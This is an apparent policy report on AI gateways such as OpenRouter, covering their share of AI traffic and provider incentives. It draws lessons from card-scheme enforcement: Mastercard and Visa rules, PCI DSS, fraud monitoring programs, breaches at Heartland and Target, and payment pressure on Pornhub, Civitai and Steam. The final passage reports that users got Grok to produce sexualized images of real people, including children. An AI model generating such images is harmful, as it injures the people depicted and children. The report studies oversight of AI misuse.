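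## How much AI use can avoid the gateway?

A direct account with a provider is one of several ways to reach a model without a gateway, and most AI use already happens through one of the others.

### OpenRouter's share of AI use

OpenRouter reported 10 trillion tokens a day in August, or about 300 trillion a month, but its traffic has more than tripled since then. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) gives a total of 790 trillion for October. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 250 trillion for the last full week of November, a pace of about 1,070 trillion a month.

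Google publishes the most useful figures for comparison. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company's products processed more than 3,200 trillion tokens a month in May. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts OpenAI's API at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion a day.

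| Total | Date | Tokens a month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | August 2026 | About 300 trillion | Requests sent through OpenRouter |
| OpenRouter | October 2026 | 790 trillion | The same |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | About 1,070 trillion | The same, at one week's pace |
| Google's API | October 2026 | About 1,400 trillion | Use by outside customers |
| All Google products | May 2026 | Over 3,200 trillion | Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini app, as well as the API |
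| OpenAI's API | Late 2025 | About 260 trillion | Use by outside customers, without ChatGPT |

In October, OpenRouter handled a little over half as many tokens as Google's API. But in May the API accounted for only about a quarter of Google's total, and the rest came from Google's own products, which no outside gateway carries. If Google's total has grown as fast as its API traffic since May, it reached about 5,400 trillion tokens in October, nearly seven times OpenRouter's total. Including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese companies would probably bring OpenRouter's share of all AI use below 10 percent.

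This estimate is rough, partly because OpenRouter and Google both count the tokens when OpenRouter sends Google a request. Microsoft's figures are hard to compare. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* reports that Microsoft's Foundry catalogue has more than 40,000 paying customers, but a customer count is a poor measure of token use. Other gateways also carry traffic, so a baseline that several of them adopted would cover more than OpenRouter's share.

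Token counts are also a poor measure of how many chances for misuse pass through a gateway. Agents sent 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made 21 percent of its requests, because an agent resends the same instructions and files to the model at every step. OpenRouter handled 209 billion requests in the year to November, or about 570 million a day. That would be roughly one request every two days for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

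OpenRouter's coverage is better for open-weight models, where a baseline would help most because many of their hosts do little to monitor misuse. These models handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of November 23. However, some of this traffic goes to the models' own developers. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek and Tencent alone served 29 percent of OpenRouter's tokens on November 27.

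### Who takes the other routes

Large buyers have the clearest reason to deal directly with a developer or cloud catalogue. OpenRouter's standard fee is 5.5 percent of spending, according to Contrary Research's profile of the company. A hobbyist who spends $20 a month would save about a dollar a month by leaving, while a company that spends $10 million a year would save $550,000. That would pay for a few engineers to build and maintain the connections the company would then need. Others run LiteLLM's routing software on their own servers. Its users in April included Netflix, Adobe and Stripe, and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter four months later.

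Buying directly from a provider does not necessarily weaken safety, since a leading developer may check its customers more closely than a gateway can. The main loss is the gateway's monitoring across providers, which could have revealed misuse split among several of them.

Most people don't choose how their questions reach a model. They open ChatGPT or the Gemini app, which send questions straight to the developer, so only the developer's own rules apply. The Gemini app now has more than a billion monthly users. These apps cost users little or nothing, although each limits them to the models it offers.

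Running an open-weight model on one's own machines bypasses both the provider and the gateway, so no outside company filters the text or keeps a record. This suits researchers, hobbyists and companies with confidential data, but also criminals. It rarely saves a small user money. Owners of AI agents paid OpenRouter an average of 12 cents per million tokens in the week of November 9. At that rate, a billion tokens cost about $120, far less than the hardware for a large model. People who run their own models mostly want privacy, control or a model that doesn't refuse requests.

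Switching to a laxer gateway is much easier. Many gateways accept requests in OpenAI's format, so an application may need only small changes. The customer may lose some choice of models and providers, but new gateways keep appearing. For example, Merge, which sells connections between business programs, launched one in March 2026.

Relays attract people whom developers refuse to serve or who can't afford official prices. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. Zhang and colleagues examined 92 research projects that called models through an API, all from two AI conferences in 2024, and found that 21 used at least one relay. Relays may cheat their customers and often close, but 11 of the 17 in the study ran on open-source software, mostly the same program and its offshoot, so a new one is easy to set up. Strict baseline rules can therefore push customers toward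 the sellers with the least supervision.

### Which providers need the gateway?

The number of providers on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in the year to November. Many of them run the same open-weight models, which makes any one host easy to replace. In late August, 38 of the 82 providers whose usage Vantage observed earned less than $10,000 a day through OpenRouter.

Exclusion from the gateway hurts a provider more if it has few customers of its own. Phala earned an estimated $60,000 a day through OpenRouter in August, or about $22 million a year. If Miller is right that Phala was one of the three providers OpenRouter removed in November, the removal put roughly that much in sales at risk.

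OpenAI is in a much stronger position than Phala. Vantage estimates that customers spent $6.7 million a day on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter in late November, about 26 percent of all spending there. At the standard fee, OpenRouter would earn about $370,000 a day from those sales, compared with about $3,300 a day from Phala's in August. OpenAI also sells directly, in its own apps and through other companies' clouds, so many customers would follow it if it left OpenRouter.

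OpenAI would still lose some of these sales, which come to about $2.4 billion a year, because some customers would switch to another model instead of opening a new account. It would also lose a useful testing ground. Before releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI offered it on OpenRouter under other names to see how developers responded.

Exclusion deters a provider only if the profit it would lose is greater than the cost of complying. The following figures are invented:

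| | Small host | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales through the gateway | $20 million | $500 million |
| Share of those sales lost after exclusion | 80% | 10% |
| Profit on each dollar of sales | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Yearly profit lost | $3.2 million | $20 million |
| Yearly cost of complying | $1 million | $30 million |
| Cheaper choice | Comply | Leave |

The developer sells 25 times as much through the gateway but loses only about six times as much profit, because most of its customers follow it. Complying is expensive because a logging rule, for example, might force it to change its service for all customers, including those who buy directly. It could run a separate version for the gateway, but that would cost money too.

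The small host's decision also depends on the chance of getting caught. If it expects the gateway to detect only one violation in four, its expected loss falls to $800,000, and cheating becomes cheaper than complying. Canary tokens and repeated tests therefore catch individual offenders and also make the threat of exclusion credible to everyone else.

### Competition between strict and lax gateways

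Suppose two gateways each have a million customers, 100 of whom are abusive. Only one starts requiring user codes and 30 days of logs. Ninety of its abusive customers leave for the other, along with 5 percent of its honest customers, who dislike the logging or the extra work.

The strict gateway now has about one abusive customer in 95,000, while the lax one has about one in 5,500, but there are still 200 abusive customers in total. The rule has moved misuse to the lax gateway, and the strict one has lost about 50,000 honest customers because of it. The strict gateway could win those customers back if developers cut off the lax one over the abuse. Otherwise, it has a good reason to drop the rule.

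Some evidence suggests that customers pay for stricter gateways, so these can coexist with cheap ones. *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (Asplund, 2026) argues that LiteLLM's security breach in March accelerated competition to build a trusted gateway. Contrary Research reports that more than 3,000 engineering teams use Portkey, an OpenRouter rival with more detailed content checks. It also reports that some large companies cannot send data through OpenRouter's cloud, which may be one reason they choose LiteLLM. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) describes a market split between marketplaces like OpenRouter, public gateways like Vercel's, and private gateways inside companies' own networks.

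Other evidence suggests that many customers care mainly about price. Between early January and late November, the average token price on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent as customers moved to cheaper open-weight models. Customers also switch quickly. Vantage estimates that in the week to November 27, DeepSeek's traffic more than tripled while Tencent's fell by 81 percent.

The Dragos study was a natural test of how much customers care about privacy. It became public on November 19, and OpenRouter told customers about the affected providers within days. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts OpenRouter's traffic at 210 trillion tokens for the week ending November 22. Traffic was about a fifth higher the following week. Some privacy-conscious customers may have left, but too few to show in the total.

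Even customers who want strict controls mostly want to protect their own data and systems. A bank will pay to keep its prompts private or to stop its agents from sending money to a thief. It gains little from a rule that stops a stranger from getting help with a weapon, and it may oppose the logging that such a rule requires. A gateway operator could give the bank a selfish reason to support the rule by pointing out that abusive customers can get a shared account blocked for everyone. Without some benefit like this, competition will favor privacy and reliability over checks on misuse.

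### What would widen coverage

Large buyers could make the baseline a condition of purchase. A hospital group might require every software supplier to send its AI requests through a gateway that meets the baseline. A government that buys AI through a single platform could do the same. Suppliers often use the same setup for all their customers, so a few big buyers could affect many smaller ones.

Insurers could offer a discount instead. A company that pays $200,000 a year for cyber insurance would save $30,000 with a 15 percent discount, which might cover the cost of changing gateways. But an insurer will reward only safeguards that reduce its claims. It has good reason to care about stolen prompts, but much less reason to care about harm to strangers unless courts hold the insured company responsible.

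Developers have the most direct power. They already prohibit unauthorized resale, and they could also supply only gateways that meet the baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 43 percent of spending on OpenRouter, according to Vantage's estimates, so a large marketplace would struggle without them. Developers might also prefer direct sales, where they keep more of the money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic pays its cloud partners a share of the revenue from models sold through them.

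At present, an application that leaves a strict gateway can find the same models elsewhere. If developers sold their proprietary models only through approved channels, the application would lose access to those models, much as a shop that leaves a card scheme loses the customers who pay with its cards. This approach cannot reach people who run open-weight models themselves, and it gives developers no control over a host that needs only published weights.

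## How do card schemes make competing banks follow common rules?

Visa and Mastercard already have the kind of power over shops that a gateway would need over hosts. Both are card schemes, companies that carry payment messages between banks and write the rules those banks must follow on security, fraud and which merchants they may serve. The banks accept these common rules even though they compete with each other.

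### One payment, four parties

Besides the scheme, a card payment involves a cardholder, a merchant and a bank on each side. The issuer is the cardholder's bank, and the acquirer is the bank that connects the merchant to the scheme. Suppose Maria buys a $100 pair of shoes from an online shop:

1. The shop sends her card number and the price to its acquirer.
2. The acquirer passes the request to the scheme, which forwards it to Maria's issuer.
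3. The issuer checks that she has enough money or credit, looks for signs of fraud, and approves the payment within seconds.
4. Over the next day or two, the issuer pays the acquirer through the scheme, and the acquirer pays the shop. The banks and the scheme keep small fees.

If the shoes never arrive, Maria complains to her issuer, which can reverse the payment. This reversal, called a chargeback, takes the $100 from the acquirer, which then collects it from the shop if the shop still has the money. An acquirer that signs up a travel agency could owe refunds on thousands of holidays if the agency goes bankrupt. Acquirers therefore have good reason to check merchants before accepting them.

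### Contracts with banks only

Under the rulebook Mastercard (2026) published in June, a company that wants to issue cards or serve merchants must have legal authority to handle financial transactions. Banks must also answer to a government supervisor. A licensed bank is "entirely responsible" for its card business and may not transfer that responsibility.

Merchants hold no such license. Visa treats them as indirect participants, and its rules make the acquirer responsible for overseeing them and for their losses. Visa refers merchants to their agreement with the acquirer for requirements beyond the public rules. A scheme can therefore reach millions of merchants while policing far fewer banks, which have assets to lose and cannot easily disappear.

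In AI, the gateway is the closest match to an acquirer. It admits hosts much as an acquirer admits merchants, collects customers' money and pays the hosts. But a gateway that writes its own baseline is also the scheme, so no higher body can fine it for admitting a careless host. To separate the two roles, several gateways would have to join a common body that writes the baseline and holds each gateway responsible for its hosts.

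A gateway that sends its users through another gateway could take the acquirer's role on the customer side. Hugging Face, for example, could be accountable to OpenRouter for abuse by Hugging Face users. The millions of developers who sign up with OpenRouter directly have no intermediary to be accountable for them.

### The license

Mastercard can end a bank's participation immediately and without notice on any of 14 grounds. These include insolvency, false information in the application, 26 weeks without card activity, and a good-faith belief that the bank has damaged Mastercard's reputation. The bank still owes whatever it owed before, and it must cancel its cards and help any merchant that wants to keep accepting Mastercard move to another bank.

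Mastercard also uses the license to inspect banks. Each bank must have a written anti-money-laundering program, and Mastercard can order an examination of the program at the bank's expense.

A gateway could put similar terms in its provider agreement, including a right to send an auditor at the host's expense. Removing a host is also less disruptive than removing a bank, because the gateway can move traffic to another host of the same model within seconds, while a bank's customers need new cards.

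### A security standard with levels of proof

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of rules for protecting card data. It comes from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card schemes founded. The standard applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data, but Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) asks for more proof from larger merchants:

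| Level | Mastercard payments a year | Yearly proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | A full report by an approved outside assessor or a certified internal one |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | A self-assessment questionnaire, which an assessor must help validate in some cases |
| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million | A questionnaire for the acquirer, with no proof sent to Mastercard |
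| 4 | All other merchants | None, unless the law requires it |

The acquirer reports to Mastercard twice a year on its Level 1 and Level 2 merchants. Mastercard can move a merchant of any size to Level 1 after a data breach. The merchant then has 180 days from the end of a forensic investigation to prove full compliance, and Mastercard grants no extensions. Thieves have still breached companies that had passed their assessments.

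Sorting merchants by size makes sense for protecting card data, since a merchant with more payments usually has more card numbers to lose. A gateway could sort hosts the same way when setting rules for stored prompts. But a host's size is a poor predictor of whether it will return harmful answers. A tiny host that runs a powerful model with its refusals removed may be more dangerous than a large host with good filters, so the gateway should test small and large hosts alike.

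Mastercard also rewards safer technology. A merchant that makes at least 75 percent of its transactions through chip terminals can skip the yearly proof if it meets a few other conditions, such as having no recent breach. A gateway could similarly run fewer privacy checks on hosts that use hardware attestation. It should not run fewer refusal tests, because attestation does not show whether the model's answers are safe.

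### Fines on acquirers

When a merchant breaks the rules, Mastercard fines the acquirer. The table shows the maximum fines for violations of PCI DSS, alongside those for Mastercard's general rules on the integrity of the payment system:

| Violation within a year | General integrity rules | PCI DSS, Level 1 or 2 merchant | PCI DSS, Level 3 merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $25,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
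| Second | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | $75,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Fourth | $100,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |

Under the general rules, Mastercard can instead charge for each payment or device involved, which can cost far more. It can also depart from the schedule whenever it likes. A bank that objects has 30 days to request a review by Mastercard's chief franchise officer, whose decision is final.

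A gateway could collect fines easily. Providers bill OpenRouter monthly, so it could subtract a fine from the next payment. But fines of this size might not change providers' behavior much. In the earlier invented example, a small host would spend $1 million a year to comply with a baseline. At the maximum rates in the first column, it would take 12 violations in a year for the host's fines to exceed that amount. The threat of removal would still be the main reason to comply.

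### Monitoring fraud and disputes

Visa measures merchants and acquirers every month through its Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). According to the fact sheet from Visa (2025), it covers payments made without the physical card, which are mostly online, and uses this ratio:

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

Issuers file the fraud reports. Since April 1, 2026, a merchant in the United States, Canada, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region has counted as "excessive" if its ratio is at least 1.5 percent and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month.

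Suppose an online shop has these figures for one month:

| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Settled payments | 120,000 |
| Fraud reports | 800 |
| Disputes over those same payments | 700 |
| Disputes over missing or faulty goods | 420 |

The total is 1,920, which makes the ratio 1,920 ÷ 120,000, or 1.6 percent, so the shop exceeds both limits. Only 1,220 payments went wrong, about 1 percent. The other 700 events come from Visa counting a fraud report and a dispute on the same payment separately.

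The payment processor Checkout.com lists the fees in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. Visa charges nothing the first time it identifies a merchant as exceeding the limits in a 12-month period. If the merchant exceeds them again, the fee is $8 for each fraud report or dispute, or $15,360 for a month with 1,920 of them. Visa bills the acquirer, which may pass the cost on to the merchant, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

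To avoid the fee, the shop needs fewer than 1,800 events. Winning disputes will not help, because won disputes still count toward the ratio, according to Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026). But the shop can use Visa's tools to settle complaints before they become disputes. It could also bring the ratio below 1.5 percent by adding about 8,000 trouble-free payments, perhaps by splitting large orders into installments. If a gateway divided failures by total requests, hosts could similarly lower their failure rates by adding trouble-free requests.

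Acquirers face lower limits than merchants. Visa labels an acquirer "above standard" at 0.5 percent and "excessive" at 0.7 percent. These limits keep an acquirer from filling its portfolio with merchants that barely pass. If all its merchants had ratios of 1.4 percent, none of them would be excessive, but the acquirer would be at twice its own excessive limit. Once an acquirer is excessive, the $8 fee applies to all of its merchants with ratios of 0.5 percent or more.

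Mastercard has a similar program. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* lists the program's limits as 100 chargebacks and a chargeback rate of 1.5 percent. A more serious category requires at least 300 chargebacks. After a merchant spends six months over the limit, Mastercard can order a review of the acquirer at the acquirer's expense.

A body that oversaw several gateways could copy the two sets of limits, with one limit for each host and a lower one for each gateway's hosts combined. Instead of disputes, the limits would apply to failures that the gateway can confirm, such as a dangerous answer to a test request or an attempt to use a canary token.

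### The shared list of terminated merchants

Mastercard runs a shared database, MATCH Pro, to make it harder for a merchant that loses its acquirer to sign with another. Acquirers must search it before signing a merchant. When they drop a merchant for a listed reason, such as excessive fraud, illegal sales or failure to meet PCI DSS, they must add it to the database within five days. The entry stays for five years.

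The search covers business names, addresses, phone numbers, tax numbers and the owners' personal details. It also finds names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ." If another acquirer lists the merchant within a year of the search, the system alerts the acquirer that searched.

A listing is only a warning, so an acquirer may still sign the merchant. But the acquirer is then responsible for a merchant with a known bad record, so many listed merchants probably struggle to find a bank. Mastercard can fine an acquirer that fails to list a merchant, and an acquirer that later signs that merchant can bring a case against the first one. Without these penalties, a bank could pass its problem merchants to a rival without warning it.

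Gateways could share a similar list of removed hosts, with the reason and evidence for each removal. The list would also need a way to correct mistakes. Mastercard removes entries that an acquirer made in error, and merchants listed for not complying with PCI DSS can get off the list by proving they now comply.

A list of banned customers would work less well, because MATCH Pro depends on acquirers knowing who owns each business. A gateway would need identity checks like OpenAI's to know as much about its customers.

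### The chip-card liability shift

Card schemes can also change behavior by deciding who pays for fraud. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip creates a new code for each payment, which a copied stripe cannot do. This protection works only if the card has a chip and the shop's terminal reads it.

In the United States, issuers used to pay for most counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought chip terminals mainly saved money for its customers' banks. After the liability shift of October 1, 2015, if a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that could read only stripes, the acquirer paid and could pass the loss on to the shop. The issuer still paid if the shop had a chip terminal but the card had no chip. A shop facing $20,000 a year in counterfeit losses now had a reason to spend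 $5,000 on terminals.

Many shops upgraded quickly. Visa's *One Year Anniversary of U.S. Chip Card Launch Marks Significant Progress* (2016) reported that 1.46 million businesses had chip terminals after a year. Visa (2019) reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, counterfeit fraud fell by 62 percent across all US merchants and by 87 percent at those that had upgraded.

Independent figures for the first year show a smaller fall in counterfeiting. The table combines figures from the Federal Reserve (2018) and its full report, Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018):

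| United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |

Remote fraud rose by three times as much as counterfeit fraud fell. Some thieves probably moved online because copying cards had become harder, but online shopping was growing anyway. Remote use of card numbers already made up 39 percent of card fraud in 2015, and counterfeiting made up 44 percent, according to Digital Transactions' *Remote Fraud Set To Dethrone Counterfeiting*.

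Over a longer period, total fraud losses on debit cards from large US banks rose from about $7.80 per $10,000 of spending in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. Merchants' share of those losses rose from 38.3 to 49.9 percent, as PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs* reports. Together, these figures mean that fraud cost merchants about $8.80 per $10,000 in 2023, compared with about $3 in 2011. The liability shift reduced the kind of fraud that chips prevent, but thieves could still commit other kinds. A safety baseline would have the same problem if misuse moved to relays or lax gateways.

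The best candidate for a liability shift in AI is a loss of money caused by an altered command. In the earlier example, a gateway changed a $20 refund to $900, costing the shop $880. A signed answer would have exposed the change. Under a rule like the one for chips, the provider could have to pay the $880 if it did not sign its answers, and the application's owner would pay if the answers were signed but the application did not check the signatures.

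It would be enough to show that an altered command caused the loss and to identify the missing safeguard. Nobody would have to prove who altered the command, which is often impossible without a signature. Providers don't yet sign answers in this way, so the gateway would need to announce a start date well in advance.

### Harm that nobody disputes

Card schemes can count fraud because cardholders detect much of it. A cardholder who sees a charge she did not make knows the exact amount and wants her money back. The payment record identifies the shop and both banks. Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026).

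Much of the harm from AI does not produce this kind of complaint. If a host's model helps a criminal write malware, the criminal has no reason to report it. The victims know their files are locked, but they don't know whether the criminal used a model, let alone which one. Even if they found out, it would be hard to say how much of the damage the model's help had caused.

Counting complaints could even penalize the wrong hosts, because customers will get annoyed at a host that refuses too many harmless requests but may not complain about one that refuses nothing.

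The gateway would therefore have to find most failures itself. For example, it could send each host 1,000 harmful requests a month as a secret test. Under the sample safety rule, a host may answer at most 50 of them. If a host's true failure rate were 5 percent, chance alone would usually produce between 36 and 64 failures, so 80 failures would be strong evidence that the host's true rate was above the limit. The gateway could then charge a fee for each failure above the limit, as Visa does for disputes.

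A ratio also counts all failures equally. That is reasonable for card payments, where the loss from each failure is limited to the money at stake. But one AI answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more harm than a million minor failures, so the most serious cases need a rule that a single incident can trigger.

Mastercard has a similar program for scams. According to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard SMMP and What It Means for Merchants*, the program has been enforceable since July 24, 2026, and requires acquirers to investigate within 72 hours when a merchant is flagged for a possible scam. If they confirm the scam, the merchant immediately loses the ability to take Mastercard payments.

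A gateway that fines its hosts would also have to decide who receives the money. Mastercard passes some of the fines it collects for excessive chargebacks to the issuers that had to process them. A failed safety test has no victim to compensate, and a gateway that kept the money would profit from its hosts' failures. The fines could instead pay for an independent tester.

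## Where has card-scheme enforcement failed?

Card schemes can inspect, fine and expel the businesses in their networks. Even so, thieves have robbed companies that had recently passed security assessments, and merchants have lost millions of dollars in penalties they considered unjustified. Payment companies have also treated sellers of similar content very differently.

### Breaches at certified companies

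Heartland Payment Systems processed about 4.2 billion card payments a year for more than 250,000 US merchants. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had been copying card data inside its network. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems* notes that many people at the time believed it was the largest data breach in US history.

Assessors had certified Heartland several times under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, most recently in April 2008. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains what they missed:

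1. An old web form had a flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form and the database runs them.
2. In late 2007, attackers used the flaw to enter Heartland's corporate network.
3. They spent almost six months hiding their activity and trying to reach the separate network that handled payments.
4. They installed a program that copied card numbers and expiry dates as payments passed through.

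The attackers were therefore probably already inside the corporate network when Heartland passed its April 2008 assessment. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, argued afterwards that auditors should look beyond the payment network, since thieves can reach it from other networks. He also complained that criminals had used the same method against other companies for months. About 100 companies carried out PCI assessments, but competition and client confidentiality may have kept them from sharing what they learned.

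Target, a large US retailer, had an even more recent certificate. It told the Senate that the security company Trustwave had certified it on September 20, 2013. In November and December, thieves stole 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers (Weiss and Miller, 2014, *The Target Data Breach*). By the following April, Target had reported $61 million in costs.

Days after the breach became public, Target hired Verizon to test its security. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results, which showed that an attacker inside Target's network could reach every cash register in every store. The certificate had given customers and banks little protection against that weakness.

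Visa had already answered this kind of criticism after the Heartland breach. In a statement quoted by Dissent (2009) in *Pointer*, Visa said forensic reviews had found that no breached company was fully compliant when it was breached. Fox Rothschild (2009) reported that Heartland fell out of compliance sometime after its April 2008 audit. Carr insisted that Heartland was certified when the breach happened. Both accounts can be true, because an assessor checks a company on particular dates, while the standard applies every day.

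But Visa's observation is weak evidence that the standard prevents breaches. Suppose a standard has 200 requirements and a careful company has a 99.5 percent chance of meeting each one on any given day. If the requirements are independent, the company meets all 200 on only 37 percent of days. Investigators would find a violation at nearly two-thirds of such companies, whether or not they had been breached. To show that compliance helps, Visa would have to compare breached companies with similar ones that were not breached. Visa's more modest claim, that compliance is the best available protection but no guarantee, is easier to defend.

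The schemes punished Heartland but kept it in business. Visa removed it from the public list of validated companies but let it continue processing under strict conditions. Heartland passed a new assessment on April 30, 2009, and returned to the list within days. Electronic Payments International reports that its payment volume rose 17.4 percent year over year in the first quarter of 2009, so few merchants seem to have left. The financial cost was more serious, as Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million in a settlement Visa later announced.

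### The Genesco penalties

The retailer Genesco also suffered a breach of its card systems. About six months later, Visa fined Genesco's two acquiring banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third Bank, $5,000 each, according to The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for Data Breach*. In early 2013, Visa charged them far more, to recover counterfeit losses and other banks' operating expenses.

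Out-Law News (2013) gives the disputed total as $13,298,900.16. Genesco's contracts with the two banks required it to cover any such penalties, so the banks took the money from its accounts. Because Genesco would pay, the banks had little reason to contest the penalties with Visa.

Genesco sued Visa on March 7, 2013. Digital Transactions' *Retailer Genesco Sues Visa To Recover $13 Million in Disputed PCI Fines* suggests that this was the first lawsuit by a retailer against a card scheme over the security standard. Genesco made three main arguments:

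- It had complied with PCI DSS throughout. The thieves' software captured card data at a point where the standard allowed the data to travel unencrypted.
- Visa had ignored its own conditions for the charges, which included a violation that made the theft possible and at least 10,000 stolen accounts.
- The fines did not reflect any actual damage to Visa.

If the first argument is correct, thieves can rob a company that follows every rule, contrary to Visa's statement about earlier breaches.

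Visa declined to comment on the lawsuit, but there is a reasonable case for such charges. When thieves steal card numbers, the banks that issued the cards have to replace them and refund customers. A formula that moves those costs to the breached merchant's side can compensate thousands of banks faster than separate lawsuits could. The formula becomes unfair if the scheme applies it wrongly and the merchant can object only after paying.

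It is unclear how the case ended, but Genesco could afford to bring it. Finextra's *Retailer sues Visa over data breach penalties* compares it with an earlier dispute in which Cisero's, a Utah restaurant, was pursuing its bank over $90,000 in Visa and Mastercard fines. A restaurant's legal fees could easily exceed that amount.

### Pornhub, Civitai and the game stores

Card schemes and payment processors (companies that handle card payments for merchants) also influence what merchants sell. In December 2020, a New York Times column accused Pornhub of showing videos of rape and child sexual abuse. Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020) reports that Mastercard ended the use of its cards on the site on December 10 because its investigation had confirmed unlawful content. Visa suspended its cards before finishing its own investigation. Mastercard ordered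 the banks that connected Pornhub to its network to stop accepting its cards there (BNN Bloomberg, 2020).

Pornhub removed millions of videos within days of the cut-off, and Payment Expert (2026) cites the removal as proof that this kind of pressure works. Pornhub had banned uploads by unverified users two days before the cut-off, while Mastercard was investigating, so the threat alone may have had some effect.

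The schemes acted quickly once the story was in the news, but the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had asked both to drop Pornhub earlier that year. After the schemes acted, Pornhub's advertising business, TrafficJunky, could still take cards. Mastercard (2022) ordered banks to suspend TrafficJunky 20 months later, saying a court ruling had revealed advertising revenue it had not known about.

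Civitai, a site where people share AI models and generate images, faced pressure from a payment processor it did not name. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in the spring of 2025 the site banned several kinds of sexual content and made images of real people harder to find. The processor dropped Civitai anyway. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gave users three days' notice, but the processor stopped service a day early without warning.

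Civitai then banned models and images depicting real people. According to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, new payment companies had made this a condition of continuing negotiations. The ban addressed a real harm, since people had used the site to make sexual images of others without their consent. Much of the other adult content remained. By October, Civitai had moved card payments to a separate site without adult content and kept the original site for users who wanted fewer restrictions (Civitai, 2025).

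Pressure over payments on game stores mostly affected fiction. In July 2025 the campaign group Collective Shout wrote to the heads of PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other payment companies about games depicting rape and incest. That month Steam, the dominant store for PC games, removed some adult games and told developers to follow payment companies' standards. Biometric Update's *Should payment processors dictate online safety compliance* describes how a smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games to keep access to Stripe and PayPal.

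Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denied that the company had evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. But Valve, which owns Steam, told GamingOnLinux (2025) that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had instead spoken to payment processors and their banks. When Valve replied that it sold only legal games, the processors rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. Spilled's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions* quotes the rule as covering sales that "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation."

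Both accounts could be accurate, because a vague rule can make a bank cautious even if Mastercard never asks it to block anything. Suppose a bank expects to earn $200 a year from sales of a controversial game and sees a 1 percent chance of a $25,000 fine. Its expected fine is $250, so it would rather have the game removed, even if the game is lawful. Valve then has nobody to appeal to, since each company can say that another one made the decision.

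Vague rules also confuse the people who apply them. During the dispute, some Stripe support staff told callers that the company did not allow LGBTQ content, adult or not. Stripe said those employees were mistaken, according to Aftermath's *Stripe Says Support Team Reps Were 'Totally Wrong' About LGBTQ Content Ban*.

### The attorneys general and Grok

On August 22, 2025, state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, urging them to do more about deepfakes, here meaning AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent (State Attorneys General, 2025). The letter had 47 signatories, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025).

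A group of attorneys general wrote to payment companies to ask how each one found and cut off sellers of deepfakes and deepfake tools. They asked the companies to commit to doing more and to search for such sellers instead of waiting for complaints, citing the actions against Pornhub and Civitai as precedents. The letter was a request and expressed respect for the companies' free-speech rights. One signatory, the South Carolina Attorney General, was blunter, warning of "potential legal consequences" in *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025).

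Four months later, users of X began using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 20,000 images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8 and found 101 sexualized images of children. From this it estimated that Grok made 23,000 such images in those 11 days, or one every 41 seconds, according to Briefly's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*. Some of the images probably broke the law, but the estimate does not show how many.

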